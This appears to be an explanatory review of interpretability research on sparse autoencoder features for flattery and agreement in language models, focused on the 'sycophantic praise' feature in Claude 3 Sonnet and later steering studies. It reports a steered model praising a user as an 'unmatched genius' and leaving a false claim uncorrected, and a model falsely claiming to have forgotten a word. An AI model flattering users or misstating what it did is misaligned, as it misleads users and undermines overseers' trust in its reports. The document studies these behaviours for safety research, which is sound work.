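# Sparse autoencoder features for flattery, agreement and personas in language models

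## What a feature is and what it means to clamp one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger one, using only a few units at a time from a very large set. Researchers call these units features. An SAE for a large language model can have millions of features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge or a bug in a program. Researchers have found features that respond to flattery, to the helpful assistant that chat models play by default, and to malicious characters. They can also clamp a feature, which means forcing it to a high or low value while the model runs, and observe how the model's replies change.

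*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, traces the method to sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers used in the 1990s to describe an image as the sum of a few patterns from a large stock. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model from Anthropic. Their group had earlier shown that it worked on a single-layer transformer, but it was an open question whether it would work on a model that people used.

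### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back. The vector after layer $\ell$ is therefore a plain sum:

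$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention heads, which move information between tokens, and $m_k$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one token. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector that an experimenter adds halfway through the network reaches all the later layers unless one of them cancels it. Steering, the practice of changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output, relies on this.

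The stream's individual coordinates have no special standing, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, gives a model with identical outputs. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may run at any angle to the coordinates. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. In a well-known example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) add in *Toy Models of Superposition* that most of a network's computation is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in a single step if it lies along a direction. Recovering a concept from a nonlinear format would take several steps.

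A residual stream has between hundreds and tens of thousands of dimensions, and text refers to far more things than that. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension could already have written to the stream. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

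The drawback is interference, which a small experiment from the toy-model paper illustrates. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, pointing towards the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also registers as about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours, even when they are absent. A threshold can remove these small false readings as long as few features are active together, though the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it also shrinks the genuine values.

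None of this is settled for real language models. Elhage's group thought it very unclear which of their toy results would carry over. Barez and colleagues regard linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They also point out that superposition remains a hypothesis. Its usual sign is neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but such neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons to represent each concept separately. SAEs and similar methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so an SAE's success does not prove the superposition hypothesis. Work on flattery or personas needs only the weaker assumption that these particular concepts lie roughly along directions.

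### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Templeton's group trained its SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where the researchers expected abstract concepts to be easiest to find. Let $x$ be the residual stream vector at one token, with $D$ dimensions, rescaled so that its squared length averages $D$. The SAE has $F$ features, with $F$ much larger than $D$. Its encoder computes a value for each feature:

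$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The dot product measures how well $x$ matches the pattern $w^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ that the feature has learned to detect. The bias $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ sets how good the match must be, and ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, switches the feature off when the match falls short. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

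$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

It starts from a constant vector $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ and adds each active feature's own vector $w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$, scaled by the feature's value. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise a loss, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\; \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert_2 \;\right]$$

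The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ penalises inaccurate reconstruction. This term alone would not produce interpretable features, because with more features than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to reconstruct a vector exactly, and most of them use a meaningless mixture of many features. The sum over features penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few features. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ long, without becoming any sparser.

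For convenience, we can move that length out of the vector and into the number, which leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. The feature direction is then $d_i = w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i / \lVert w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$, which has length 1, and the feature's activation is $a_i(x) = f_i(x)\,\lVert w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original activations, so the features could be missing up to 35% of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

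The sparsity penalty in the loss depends on the size of activations as well as their number, so features tend to activate more weakly than they should, an effect known as shrinkage. Later SAEs often enforce sparsity differently. A Top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values at each token, setting the rest to zero. A feature's "maximum" therefore depends on the SAE that produced it, and clamping to five times the maximum is not equally strong in different models' SAEs.

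The loss used to train an SAE doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers name the features afterward. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what SAEs are good for, distinguishes a feature, which is a number that the network computes, from a concept, which is a quality that a text has or lacks. To connect them, researchers commonly show a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the strong ones share. A label such as "sycophantic praise" is therefore a guess about what makes that number high, and it can be too broad or too narrow. How well a label fits also depends on the size of the SAE. Of the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven narrower ones.

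### Clamping a feature

To clamp a feature is to hold its activation at a chosen value while the model runs, whatever value it would have taken. Templeton and colleagues do this in four steps. They run the model up to the middle layer and pass the residual stream vector $x$ through the SAE. They split $x$ into the rebuilt part and the error, which is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild:

$$x = \hat{x} + e(x)$$

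Inside the rebuilt part they replace the activation $a_i(x)$ of one feature with a fixed value $c$. They then add the error back, unchanged, and let the remaining layers run on the result. Everything except the one feature cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + \left(c - a_i(x)\right) d_i$$

They do this at every token position, in the user's text as well as in the model's reply.

How the experimenter treats the error matters because the error is large. Suppose the SAE rebuilds the two-dimensional vector $x = (0.4,\ 3)$ as $(0.4,\ 2.5)$, leaving an error of $(0,\ 0.5)$. If the feature's direction is $(1,\ 0)$, its value is 0.4, and clamping it to 10 changes the rebuilt vector to $(10,\ 2.5)$. The experimenter then adds the error back, and the model continues from $(10,\ 3)$. Without the error, the second coordinate would also drop from 3 to 2.5, and nobody could tell whether a change in the reply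 came from the feature or from that drop.

Fixed addition is a simpler operation. The experimenter picks a strength $\alpha$ and adds the same vector everywhere:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Fixed addition does not use the encoder or depend on the feature's value at the token. To see how it differs from clamping, suppose the direction has length 1 and the highest activation observed for the feature is 2. Clamping to 5 times the maximum then means $c = 10$. Suppose fixed addition also uses $\alpha = 10$.

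| Activation at the token | Clamping adds | Total after clamping | Fixed addition adds | Total after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Clamping sets a feature to the same value at every token, which erases the differences that showed where the concept occurred. Adding a fixed amount raises the value at every token and keeps those differences. At high strengths the choice hardly matters. Features are off at most tokens, where the two operations give the same result, and even if the feature stood at 2 at its strongest token, clamping to 8 gives 8 there and adding 8 gives 10. Near zero the difference is considerable. Clamping to 0, which researchers call ablation, removes 2 where the feature stood at 2 and changes nothing where it was off. Subtracting a fixed 2 would also push every unrelated token to $-2$, a value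 the encoder can never produce. Experimenters do not always make clear which operation they used. Peng and colleagues, for example, summarise one large test of SAE steering as "increasing the value of this feature".

Clamping isolates a feature less well than the equation suggests. The later layers receive only $x'$, and because feature directions overlap, a push of 9.6 along one of them also moves $x'$ some way along its neighbours, as in the pentagon. Templeton's group also found that interesting results usually required values outside the range the feature reached on the SAE's training data, and they typically tried values between $-10$ and 10 times the feature's maximum on that data. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, so one alone has to make up for the rest. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating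 a single token.

### Contrastive directions

An SAE produces its directions without anyone specifying a concept beforehand. If the trait is already known, there is a shorter route. The researcher collects a set $P$ of examples with the trait and a set $N$ of examples without it, records the residual stream vector for each at some chosen layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other:

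$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} x_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} x_n$$

The result is a contrastive direction. Persona vectors, which later work uses for character traits, are of this kind. Suppose two flattering replies give the vectors $(4, 3, 2)$ and $(2, 1, 2)$, and two honest replies give $(1, 2, 2)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$. The averages are $(3, 2, 2)$ and $(1, 1, 2)$, and so

$$v = (3, 2, 2) - (1, 1, 2) = (2, 1, 0)$$

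The third coordinate has the same value in all four replies, so it cancels out. The second may cause a problem. If it tracks the length of a reply, and the flattering replies were longer, then part of $v$ represents length, and adding $v$ to the model's activations will make replies longer as well as more flattering. The formula keeps any difference between the two sets, intended or not, so the only protection is to choose the examples carefully. An SAE may separate length from flattery without help, but it may also have no feature for the concept at all. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton's group found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

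Experimenters normally steer with a contrastive direction by adding a fixed multiple of it, $x' = x + \alpha v$. When Templeton and colleagues tried such vectors, they tuned $\alpha$ by hand, lowering it when the output turned to nonsense and raising it when nothing happened. Because $\alpha$ is not scaled to an observed maximum, "5 times" doesn't mean the same thing as it does for a clamped feature. Anyone comparing the two methods has to account for a difference in strength as well as direction.

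### Sycophancy, praise and agreement

Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or good judgement. For example, a user who has just quit a job asks whether $14,000 in savings will cover a year of spending $2,000 a month. The money will last only seven months, but the model replies that the user will be fine. This reply is sycophantic even though it contains no compliment and the user made no claim for the model to endorse.

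Sycophantic praise consists of undeserved compliments. For example, a user asks for a frank opinion of a clumsy poem with half its rhymes missing, and the model calls it a masterful work by a rare talent.

Sycophantic agreement is the form that consists of endorsing a mistaken or unsupported claim. A user remarks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model answers that this is quite right. (The capital is Canberra.)

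In each case, whether the reply is at fault depends on the facts as well as the words. "This is a masterful poem" is an accurate verdict on some poems, and "quite right" is the correct answer to a user who says Canberra is the capital of Australia. A feature that activates on all compliments is therefore a weaker finding than one that activates only on undeserved ones, though the two would look similar in a list of flattering texts. The forms can also occur together, as when a model congratulates a user on a false discovery.

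### Three claims about a feature

Papers on features make three kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a feature responds to a concept, such as a feature that activates when a text contains flattery. The second is that forcing the feature changes what the model does, so that clamping it high makes the model flatter users. The third is that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the feature, which would mean that the feature is part of the cause when the model flatters a user without clamping.

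To check what a feature responds to, researchers look at the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the proposed label). Strong activations matched their labels well, and weak ones matched less well. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It is harder to test whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, and the group left this question largely open. Even passing both tests would not show that a feature affects the model. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a feature could, in principle, respond to something consistently and have no function.

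Clamping shows what a model does when a feature is forced to a chosen value. With its Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the bridge. With a feature for errors in code at 3 times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At $-5$ times, it responded to a faulty program with the output the program would have produced without the fault. These results show that the direction affects later layers much as its label suggests. They do not show that the model uses the direction that way without intervention, because the experimenters set the feature to values it does not normally reach, on prompts where it is normally off. Templeton's group makes the same point about clamping a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum. The model produced racist abuse, which the researchers describe as forcing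 it to do something its training had taught it to resist.

To show that a behaviour depends on a feature, one has to find a case where the behaviour occurs on its own, clamp the feature to zero, and see whether the behaviour weakens. The group did this for a few factual prompts, including one about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most reduced the likelihood of the answer "Sacramento" were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which is close to the chain of reasoning one would expect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. More generally, strong activation is a poor guide to importance. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation on that prompt and the California feature 97th, and over two such prompts the correlation between how active a feature was and how much its removal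 mattered was about 0.12.

A negative result from ablation is harder to interpret than a positive one. If a model still flatters when its praise feature is clamped to zero, the feature may be irrelevant. Or the concept may be spread across several narrower features, as San Francisco is in the largest SAE, or part of it may be in the error term, which clamping doesn't change.

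## The sycophantic praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues described three features of Claude 3 Sonnet that they connected with sycophancy, and they published a steering result for one of them, which they named "sycophantic praise". When they clamped this feature to a high value, the model stopped correcting a user's false claim and called the user a genius. This is good evidence that the feature can produce flattery, though its name is still partly a guess. They reported no experiment testing whether Sonnet relied on the feature when it flattered people in ordinary conversations.

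### No chats in the training text

The model was the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic released to customers on 4 March 2024. The researchers trained all three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, where they hoped to find abstract concepts. They also chose the residual stream because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so an SAE for it takes less compute to train, and because it adds up the output of every earlier layer, so a concept built across several of those layers appears in one place. A concept that later layers help to build would still be incomplete at the middle layer.

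| SAE | Features | Dead | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones, because so many of its features are dead.

The SAEs were trained on text that resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data and included no conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. To see what a feature responds to, the researchers searched two public text collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, which also lacked such conversations. This matters little for a feature that represents a bridge or a bug in a program, but more for one that represents flattery of users, which happens in chats. The SAE had to learn its praise feature from text in which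 people, many of them fictional, praise one another. The researchers did find several features that were active on a wide variety of chat prompts, including one for the assistant role, but they did not publish the praise feature's activations on ordinary conversations.

### What activates the three features

The sycophantic praise feature is number 847723 in the smallest SAE. The group printed a few of the texts that activated it most strongly, and most of them look like film and television subtitles. In one, somebody toasts the "greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero". In another, a servant tells his master that his wisdom is beyond question. An underling answers "your Czarness, all great and powerful one", and an admirer exclaims that a man is handsome, elegant, strong and powerful. These lines are extravagant flattery, and none of them resembles a chat assistant telling a user that a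 weak essay is excellent.

The feature that the researchers nicknamed "yeah, me too" comes from the largest SAE (34M/19922975). It responds when a speaker claims to share someone else's experience, such as being an orphan, having braces or drinking. An appendix describes it as empathy, or relating to another person's experience, and lists it under deception and social manipulation. Nothing in the printed examples is deceptive, though. A person with braces can truthfully say "I have braces too", but the same words would be false coming from a chat model. The feature therefore responds to claims of shared experience, which can be used sycophantically, rather than to sycophancy itself.

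The largest SAE also has a feature for sarcastic praise (34M/19415708). Several of its examples seem to come from arguments on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. In one, a commenter tells someone that his massive intellect is wasted on the site. In another, a commenter begs for more "amazing market insight". There is also a line of dialogue in which the speaker compliments someone on a brain so big that it sticks out of his ears.

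Sarcasm is the hard case for a flattery feature because the sarcastic comments use the same words as the toast to Nero, but their writers want to belittle the person they address. A feature that tracked flattering words would be active on both, while one that tracked an effort to please would be active only on the toast. Sonnet's middle layer also contains a direction for sarcastic praise. This may suggest that the model keeps the two apart and that the praise feature is active only on flattery that the speaker wants the listener to believe, but it does not establish either.

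However, the two features belong to different SAEs, which the group trained separately. The smallest SAE may have no feature for sarcasm, in which case its praise feature could activate on both flattery and sarcastic praise. The printed examples don't settle this, because a line like "your Czarness" could itself be mockery. Running the sarcastic comments through the smallest SAE and measuring the praise feature's activation would be an easy test, but the researchers did not report doing this.

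"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports no test of the feature on compliments that the recipient has earned. It does report a comparable control for the code error feature, which was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about directions. This ruled out a general feature for typos. The equivalent control for flattery would be a teacher's praise of a good essay. If the feature is just as active there, "praise" is a more accurate name for it than "sycophantic praise".

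### "Stop and smell the roses"

In the steering experiment, a user told Sonnet, "I came up with a new saying: 'Stop and smell the roses'", and asked for its opinion. Without steering, Sonnet replied that the saying was well known and could be traced back to at least the 1800s. It explained what the saying means and added that, although the user hadn't invented it, it was a good one.

The researchers then clamped the praise feature to 5 times its maximum activation. Now Sonnet called the phrase "your new saying" and declared it brilliant. It predicted that the phrase would go down in history as one of the greatest things anyone had ever said, and finished with "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!" The correction was gone. (In the PDF edition, the number above this reply is 844723. The main text and the list of examples have 847723, as does the sentence that Willison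 (2024) copied into his blog on the day of publication, so 844723 is almost certainly a misprint.)

In the steered reply, Sonnet gave the user undeserved compliments, which is sycophantic praise, and left a false claim uncorrected, which is closer to sycophantic agreement. The feature might affect both directly, or it might affect only the compliments, and the correction might have disappeared as a side effect. A language model writes one token at a time, based on everything it has already written, so a reply that opens by calling the saying brilliant and new is unlikely to go on to say that it is two centuries old. A prompt with a mistake in it and nothing to compliment, such as a remark that Sydney is the capital of Australia, would help to separate the two explanations. The group did steer with another feature that it labelled "agreement", but printed none of the replies.

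The experiment also leaves unclear whether the feature represents an aim of pleasing the user or only that the surrounding text is flattery. The group clamped the feature at every token, including those of the user's message, so Sonnet had already processed the words "I came up with a new saying" with the feature far above its normal range before it began to answer. The feature is naturally strong in scenes where somebody is already flattering somebody else, and a model that has learned to continue text would continue such a scene with more flattery. Either interpretation could therefore explain Sonnet's reply. Clamping the feature only on the tokens of the user's message, and then only on those of the reply, would give some idea of which is right.

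Without the label, a reader could also take the steered reply for sarcasm, because a person who called someone an "unmatched genius" for quoting a proverb would probably be joking.

It is also hard to know how typical the result is. The researchers showed one prompt at one steering strength. They chose seven successful cases to compare with contrastive directions, partly because one or two example texts had been enough to find each feature. One of the seven was a sycophancy feature, evidently this one. They did not report how many similarly labeled features they tried steering with, or how many of those had no effect.

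### From one reply to ordinary flattery

Suppose someone wants to conclude that, when Sonnet flattered its users in everyday conversation, the flattery ran through this feature. The argument would need the following steps:

1. Flattering text activates the feature.
2. Forcing the feature high makes Sonnet flatter a user.
3. The feature is active when Sonnet flatters a user without any steering.
4. Switching the feature off in those conversations makes Sonnet flatter less.
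5. This is true of most of Sonnet's flattery, and not only of a few conversations.

The published evidence consists of a few examples of flattering text and a single prompt on which the feature was forced active. It does not cover flattery that occurs without steering. Sonnet corrected the user in its unsteered reply about the roses, so there was no flattery to remove, and switching the feature off in that conversation would have been uninformative.

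Clamping the feature far above its normal range gives weaker evidence of what it does within that range. If, for example, the later layers produced flattery only when the feature passed 3 times its maximum, clamping it to 5 times its maximum would make Sonnet flatter users, even though the feature had no effect on flattery at any value it normally takes. Replies with the feature clamped to a quarter, half and all of its maximum would show whether flattery increases gradually from the normal range upward. The group did not publish such a series for this feature.

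Templeton's group had a tool that could have tested the missing steps, and used it on other behaviour. It is called attribution, and it estimates how much an active feature contributes to the model's choice between two possible next tokens. Say a user shows Sonnet a clumsy poem, and Sonnet has written "This poem is" and is about to continue with "superb" rather than "clumsy". The model gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit. The attribution of feature $i$ is

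$$\mathrm{attr}_i = a_i(x)\;\, d_i \cdot \nabla_x\left(\mathrm{logit}_{\text{superb}} - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{clumsy}}\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ describes how the gap between the two scores changes as the middle-layer vector $x$ moves, and its dot product with $d_i$ gives the change per unit along the feature's direction. If the feature's activation is 0.5 and each unit widens the gap by 2, the attribution is 1. Switching the feature off should then narrow the gap by about 1, which would cut the odds of "superb" over "clumsy" by a factor of about 2.7. A feature that is off at that token has an attribution of zero, even if it works well as a steering direction.

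Attribution is an approximation because it assumes that a feature's effect is linear. The researchers therefore used it to choose candidate features, then ablated those to measure their real effect. On the two prompts where they compared the methods over all active features, the correlation was about 0.8. One prompt stated that John wanted to be alone and asked for a word for how he felt. The two features that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. When Sonnet refused a request for instructions on making methamphetamine, the feature with the highest attribution for the word "cannot" was one for harmful content in general. The researchers did not report a similar experiment on a flattering reply, which would have tested the sycophantic praise feature's role in ordinary flattery.

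The researchers' work on deception came closer to explaining a fault in Sonnet, since it started from something the model did without steering. They asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which a transformer can't do while the word is still in its context. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. This doesn't identify the cause of the false claim either, because they strengthened a feature that made the model more truthful instead of removing one that had made it less truthful. It does show that steering can change a fault the model had on its own.

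The researchers did not argue that ordinary flattery depends on the praise feature. They warned readers not to infer much from the existence of features for undesirable behaviour, and distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. They were not surprised that a model which had read countless stories containing "sycophantic yes-men" had such features, and thought it more interesting to ask when the features are active. They thought a satisfactory analysis would probably have to trace the circuits, or chains of computation, that include the features. They also said they had shown only that such features might plausibly be useful for safety, not that any of them was.

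*Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a stronger claim when it introduces its steering experiments, calling the results compelling evidence that its interpretations of features "line up with how they are used by the model". There is a fair case for this with the code error feature, which was tested in several programming languages and clamped in both directions. For the praise feature, one reply with the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum is too little evidence. The paper later acknowledges that a feature's effects might differ from what its activating texts suggest, though it says the researchers had seen no evidence of this.

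### Can the label be trusted?

Researchers name a feature largely by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. AIZI (2024), who had worked on SAEs with another team, objected to this in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on LessWrong. He wrote that naming the Golden Gate Bridge feature after its few strongest activations was like calling water "the drowning liquid". From Anthropic's chart of the feature's activations, he estimated by eye that at least 90% were weak, and that the typical one fell on text that Claude 3 Opus had rated as irrelevant to the bridge.

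The consequences depend on how the feature is used. AIZI accepted that clamping a feature to a high value works, because the label is accurate at high activations. But if developers used the code error feature as an alarm and shut a system down whenever it was active, they would mostly be reacting to text without errors, and if they raised the threshold, they would miss real errors. An alarm for flattery would face the same trade-off.

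Templeton and colleagues did not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they pointed out that the strongest ones influence the model most. They had also seen that rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. These points are a reasonable defence of the bridge feature, but they help less with flattery. The praise feature's strongest activations are on toasts to emperors, and the flattery that chat users meet is usually much milder, such as calling a doubtful business plan promising. If a sentence like that activates the feature at all, it probably does so weakly, where the label is least reliable. The group did not publish relevance ratings for the praise feature, only for the bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport features.

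A label can also fail in the opposite direction, when the feature doesn't activate on text that fits the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for this. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write 10 new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They tested an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

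Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated measure of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The low sensitivity does not seem to be due to poor new texts. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

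The 6% failure rate offers only limited reassurance about the praise label, because Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the features they sampled. They left out features that were too rare in their text and those that often stopped activating when the examples were trimmed to about ten tokens on either side, and they noted that this may favour simpler features. Whether praise is sycophantic often depends on much earlier text, such as the quality of a poem the user pasted in. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew from 65,000 features to a million, but the models differ too much in size to estimate a figure for Sonnet from that trend.

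When Tian and colleagues added an automatically written description of the feature to the instructions, the new texts became less likely to activate it. They attributed this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise. Most of the short descriptions in the appendix to the Sonnet paper were also written by a language model, Claude.

### Which praise feature?

Even an accurate label describes a feature in only one SAE, and a larger SAE may represent the same concepts with different features. Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced in a larger one by several narrower features with similar directions and related meanings. Templeton and colleagues took the term from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), their group's study of a single-layer transformer. Their example from Sonnet is a San Francisco feature. They do not report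 what happens to the praise feature in the two larger SAEs.

The appendix lists two features from the largest SAE that may be narrower relatives of the praise feature. One responds to sarcastic praise, and the other (34M/31749434) to obviously exaggerated descriptions of things, especially products in advertisements. If both had split off from a single broad feature, the praise feature in the smallest SAE would respond to overblown compliments of every kind, and "sycophantic" would describe only some of them. All three SAEs reconstruct the same residual stream, so their feature directions can be compared, and the researchers used cosine similarity to do this when they mapped the neighborhoods of other features. Doing the same for the praise feature would show whether these two are near it.

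Concept frequency gives some reason to expect a broad flattery feature in the smallest SAE. The researchers tested how common a single-word concept, such as a chemical element, city, animal or food, has to be before an SAE has a feature for it. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 in $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of live features, or roughly once in a million tokens for the smallest SAE and once in 12 million for the largest. They did not test abstract concepts like flattery. If the pattern extends to them, the smallest SAE could have a feature for flattery in general, which is common in fiction. It would be unlikely to have one for a chat assistant overpraising a user's work, which must have been rare in training text without chats.

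Larger SAEs do not just add detail to the features in smaller ones, so a feature from one SAE may have no equivalent in another. AIZI searched the appendix's list of safety-related features for counterparts in the largest SAE to the 22 features from the smallest. He found counterparts for 7 of them and concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. This evidence is limited, because the researchers never claimed that their list was complete. Some of the other 15 may have counterparts in the largest SAE that the list omits.

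Splitting can also leave gaps in what a general feature detects. Tian and colleagues describe a problem called feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate on the texts that activate a more specific one. For example, a mathematics feature may be off when an algebra feature is on, because the sparsity penalty favors using one feature even when both apply. The same could happen with praise. If a general praise feature were inactive on sarcastic compliments because a more specific feature activated instead, it would wrongly appear to distinguish sincere praise from mockery.

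The choice of SAE could therefore affect the result of the missing ablation. Clamping the smallest SAE's praise feature to zero might remove sarcasm and advertising copy along with flattery, while clamping one narrow praise feature in the largest SAE might remove too little flattery.

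## Whether praise and agreement share one internal representation

Setting the praise feature to a high value made Claude 3 Sonnet flatter a user and stopped it from correcting the user's mistake. A single internal cause for praise and agreement would explain both effects, but one reply is not enough to establish it. Researchers later tested the idea more directly on open models, whose internal activity anyone can record, and mostly found separate directions for praise and agreement. It is less clear whether agreement itself has a single representation, because the results vary with the model and with the examples being compared.

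### What each hypothesis predicts

Under the one-cause hypothesis, a single internal state, something like an aim of pleasing the user, produces both compliments and false agreement. The alternative hypothesis is that the forms of sycophancy have separate causes and little in common. It leaves open how many causes there are. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), for example, proposes three modes based on human personality traits: flattery with enthusiasm, warmth with quiet compliance, and cautious deference.

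Suppose researchers build one contrastive direction from examples of praise and another from examples of false agreement. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It should be near 1 if praise and false agreement have a single cause, and near 0, as for random directions, if they have separate causes. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

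The same number gives a first estimate of what steering will do. If $d_p$ is the praise direction, $d_a$ the agreement direction and $\theta$ the angle between them, then

$$d_a \cdot (x + \alpha\, d_p) = d_a \cdot x + \alpha \cos\theta$$

If the praise and agreement directions have a cosine similarity of 0.84, moving the activation 10 units along one also moves it 8.4 units along the other. At a cosine similarity of −0.11, the same change moves it 1.1 units backward along the other. Later layers can still combine the two directions, so researchers also have to steer the model and count how often it praises or agrees.

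Even if steering clearly showed that praise does not cause agreement, the two could still have a common cause. An early state in the model might feed two separate directions, one for praise and one for agreement. Similarly, an employee who wants to please a manager may laugh at the manager's jokes and endorse the manager's plans, and something could stop the laughter without changing the endorsements.

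### Steering praise and agreement separately

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) provides the most direct test, comparing sycophantic praise, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement. A model agrees when it gives the same answer as the user. The agreement is genuine if that answer is correct and sycophantic if it is wrong. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, the reply "I think 18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic agreement, and putting "You are brilliant" in front of it adds sycophantic praise.

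The researchers used nine sets of simple questions on arithmetic, cities, Spanish words and similar topics. They kept only questions that the model could answer without a hint from the user, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the next best one and had to appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. They then varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of a compliment independently, so that the praise direction would not also reflect whether the user was wrong. They also added near-misses such as "That's a passable question", so that the direction would not respond to just any remark about the user.

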